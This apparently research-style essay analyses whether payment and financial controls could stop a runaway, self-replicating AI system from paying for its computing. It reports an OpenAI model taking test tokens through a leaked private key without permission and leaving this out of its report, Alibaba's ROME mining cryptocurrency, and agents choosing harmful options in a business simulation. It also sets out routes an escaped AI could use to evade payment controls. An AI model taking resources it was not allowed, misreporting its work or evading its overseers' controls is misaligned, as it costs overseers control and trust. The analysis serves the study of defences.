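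These scores are more than a year old, and newer tests have focused on copying rather than money. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, agents had to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shut down parts of it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tests agents that copy themselves by breaking into other machines, which requires no money.

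If an AI system loses its wallet and breaks into a server instead of renting one, its payments stop but it keeps running. Anyone measuring only payments would find a displacement share of 0 and call the closure a success, whereas criminologists would say that the offender had switched to a different crime.

Researchers could measure displacement much more directly with AI agents than with human launderers. They could give several hundred agents the same budget and the same job in a simulated economy, close one payment channel for a randomly chosen half, and record what those agents still bought, how long it took and what it cost.

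*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published experiment. It put agents in charge of simulated businesses and told them to make money. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and agents trying to recover their losses often chose harmful options, including dark-web activity. This suggests that an agent may turn to illicit income when lawful income fails. However, the researchers had put the harmful options within the agents' reach, and an agent in the real world would have to find them.

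### Agents that already spend money

Developers now routinely give an agent an allowance of stablecoins in a wallet, which it spends on data, computing or another model's answers as it works. Much of this spending goes through x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A website lists its price, the agent's software signs a payment, and a company called a facilitator checks the payment and sends it to the blockchain.

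*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports Chainalysis's count of x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains x402 uses. In mid-2025 the running total stood at roughly 1,500. By the third quarter of 2026 it had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

Many of these payments had nothing to do with AI. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that the number of payments can't be taken as a measure of adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high number can manufacture it. Hodge's analysis for TRM Labs, *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. About half remained after he removed addresses that paid themselves and other flows that didn't look like trade. He attributes 0.6% to 7.5% of that half, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million,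 to agents. His method treats an address that always pays the same price as an ordinary script, so it may miss agents that do only one job.

Hodge puts agents' spending through x402 at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. A single runaway copy paying $168 a week this way would add 7% to 15% to that total, and a few dozen copies would be conspicuous. They could hide much more easily among ordinary stablecoin transfers, whose total volume is far larger, if the seller accepted such transfers.

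Other payment systems connect each purchase to a person. Google's AP2 records proof that a user authorised what the agent bought. Its developers handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets people buy from shops during a conversation with an AI assistant. An AI system acting for nobody would have no authorisation to show, but x402 would not require any, because it was not designed to establish who is responsible for a payment.

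The law has not settled who the customer is when an AI agent makes a payment. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent payments, notes that identification rules are written for human account holders and that no country licenses AI agents as financial institutions. Participants in a discussion recorded in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) saw agent identity as a significant point of friction with banking rules.

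*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that firms carry out "Know Your Agent" checks, asking who operates an agent, what it can do, how much it may spend, who can stop it and which legal person stands behind it. The proposal comes from researchers and has no legal force. If sellers adopted it, a system that had escaped its operator would need a person or company to vouch for it, much as a launderer needs someone to sign the papers.

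### Incidents without permission

No AI system is publicly known to have laundered money without a person asking it to. The closest case involved tokens with almost no value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked an internal research model to get a trading app working on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. The model needed test tokens to pay the fees, but had no funded wallet and no permission to spend anyone's tokens.

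On 26 June 2026, the model first tried to get free tokens from services for developers. When that failed, it checked 362 addresses whose passwords were already public and used one that had enough tokens. The logs contain reasoning about whether this was allowed, which concluded that it was acceptable because the password was public and the tokens had no cash value. The model's final report left out the spending. OpenAI discovered the incident in an audit on 25 September.

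This was displacement on a tiny scale, since one source of funds failed and the model fully replaced it at almost no cost. But nobody was trying to stop the model, and the reasoning in the logs relied on the tokens being worthless, so it might have behaved differently with real money. The three-month delay is more worrying for anyone who hopes to control such payments, because a freeze can only begin once somebody notices the problem.

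In another incident, an experimental agent called ROME, built by researchers at Alibaba, used processors meant for its own training to mine cryptocurrency. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* quotes the researchers as saying this arose "without any explicit instruction". Mining would give an AI system an income that doesn't pass through a bank, but the incident doesn't show that ROME would have spent the proceeds or hidden where they came from.

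Agents have also lost large sums. Marino and Juels describe one that tried to send a $100 tip but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another into sending $100,000 in ether. Banks can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but blockchain transfers are usually irreversible. Errors and thefts would therefore be a substitution cost for an AI system that moved from banks to cryptocurrency, though probably a smaller one as agents improve.

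### The channels one by one

Most of the older channels depend on things software doesn't have. Someone has to physically hold cash. A hawala customer normally has to bring cash to a broker and have someone collect it at the other end. Some brokers now take transfers by phone or settle in stablecoins, but an AI system that already holds stablecoins would gain little by using these brokers. Trade-based laundering needs goods and a firm at each end, and a front company needs premises, staff and believable customers.

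Obtaining a shell company would be less of a barrier to an AI system than opening the bank account that the company would need. The firms that offered Findley and colleagues anonymous companies by email might not have noticed if the customer had been software.

A bank account must be held by a legal person. An AI system could try to pass an identity check with false documents, or find someone whose account it could use. The 2025 tests suggest that the models tested could not then pass such a check, though this may have changed. Human launderers have long relied on other people's accounts, as the Chinese networks do when they borrow students' accounts.

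Cryptocurrency requires none of these things until cash-out. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend from it, and the blockchain doesn't check whether the holder is a person. Cash-out is one of the hardest steps for a human thief, who wants to pay for a house or a car. An AI system that needs only computing power may be able to skip it by buying from a seller who takes cryptocurrency.

Qu and colleagues name services that accept cryptocurrency for a model's answers or for cloud computing. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that copies itself to servers it rents on a commercial marketplace with real Bitcoin. The software shows that a program can pay for its own servers without a bank account, although a seedbox, which is a server for sharing files, needs far less computing than a large AI model.

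### Why the payments might move easily

An AI system could reroute money more easily than a trafficker partly because it works faster. A trafficker needs months to set up front companies and weeks to find a reliable courier, whereas an AI system could contact a thousand sellers in an afternoon. If 99% of them followed a rule against serving it, ten would still be willing to. Its copies could also share whatever one of them learned, while human criminals often stay with an expensive method because they don't know of a cheaper one.

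An AI system could use people to do what software cannot. Qu and colleagues mention a website where agents can already hire humans for physical tasks. Marino and Juels add that a worker or supplier may not realise that the customer is an AI. They also argue that programs on a blockchain can make hiring easier by holding the payment and releasing it once the work is done, so that neither side has to trust the other. This works best for tasks that a computer can verify, such as delivering a file, and less well for tasks such as delivering cash, because a program cannot confirm that a courier handed over all the banknotes.

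*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for systems that nobody can shut down, and says access to a wallet could make them more dangerous. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments can make self-funding systems rarer but can't rule them out, because a system can spread its copies across several companies and countries.

The argument holds only if the AI system has money or can earn it, some seller with suitable computers will take cryptocurrency without asking who is paying, and the authorities can't tell which wallets belong to the system. The second condition is the most doubtful for a large model. A cheap server is easy to find, but the specialised processors that large models run on are expensive, and relatively few companies rent them out in large numbers. An agent could instead run on a cheap server and buy another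 model's answers from a company, but that company could cut it off.

### Why they might stop

Public ledgers make an AI system's payments easier to follow than cash. Once investigators have identified one wallet, they can look for others that it paid. Creating thousands of wallets doesn't necessarily help the system hide. A mixer such as Tornado Cash hides each user among strangers, and the system's own wallets don't provide that cover if investigators already suspect all of them.

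Issuers can also freeze stablecoins. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money paid through x402 was in USDC, so one company could block nearly all of it. An AI system could switch to a currency without an issuer, but the currency's price would fluctuate and fewer sellers would accept it. Marino and Juels think that giving agents cryptocurrency creates new dangers, but they accept that freezes, traceable ledgers and controls at cash-out would all reduce those dangers.

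The most promising place to intervene may be the company that sells the computing. If it identifies its customers, it matters little whether they pay by card, stablecoin or Bitcoin, so one check tightens every payment channel. A server also has to be paid for repeatedly, much as the spam sellers needed a bank that would keep taking their customers' cards. But the experience of tax havens suggests that it would be critical for the check to cover enough sellers. French deposits grew in havens that had no treaty with France, and an AI system's payments could likewise move to sellers that did not check.

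Trying many sellers quickly could also expose the AI system to the police. Suppose that police secretly run 1% of the sellers that ask no questions, as Dutch police ran the drug market Hansa. A human customer who tries two sellers has about a 2% chance of meeting the police. A system that tries 100 has about a 63% chance, and if it met them, the police would see its wallet and what it was trying to buy.

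All this depends on somebody noticing the payments and on sellers, issuers and governments acting quickly. Garantex stayed open for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it, partly because Russia did not want to close it. A country or company that benefited from an AI system might protect it in a similar way.

### Delay, punishment and other differences from criminals

Delay could be the most important part of an AI system's substitution cost, because the system stops running if its server is shut off before it finds another way to pay. It may have saved a copy elsewhere, but something has to start that copy. A trafficker can usually wait a week with little harm because he can store his cash.

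Qu and colleagues point out that a population of copies survives only if it starts new ones faster than others can shut them down. Suppose that 100 copies together start ten new ones a day and server companies close eight, so the population grows by two a day. If the authorities then block the usual way of paying, and the delay in finding another cuts new copies to seven a day, the population shrinks by one a day. The control would have worked even if every payment eventually moved to another channel, which would make the displacement share 1.

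Many financial controls also rely on punishment, which is hard to apply to software. A shopkeeper may refuse to launder money because he fears prison, and a freeze on a named person works because every bank can check the name. An AI system has no legal name, and nobody knows whether the threat of shutdown would deter it or make it hide more carefully. Its motives are also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, but the later incidents at OpenAI and Alibaba show that agents sometimes take resources that nobody offered them.

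The people an AI system hired would be easier to deter. Someone who lends it a bank account can go to prison. That person can also keep the money, as Babak Zanjani did when Iran's government relied on him. A cartel can threaten a thief's family or send someone to his door. An AI system could refuse to pay the thief again, but to threaten him in person it would have to hire somebody else, who could also take the money or go to the police.
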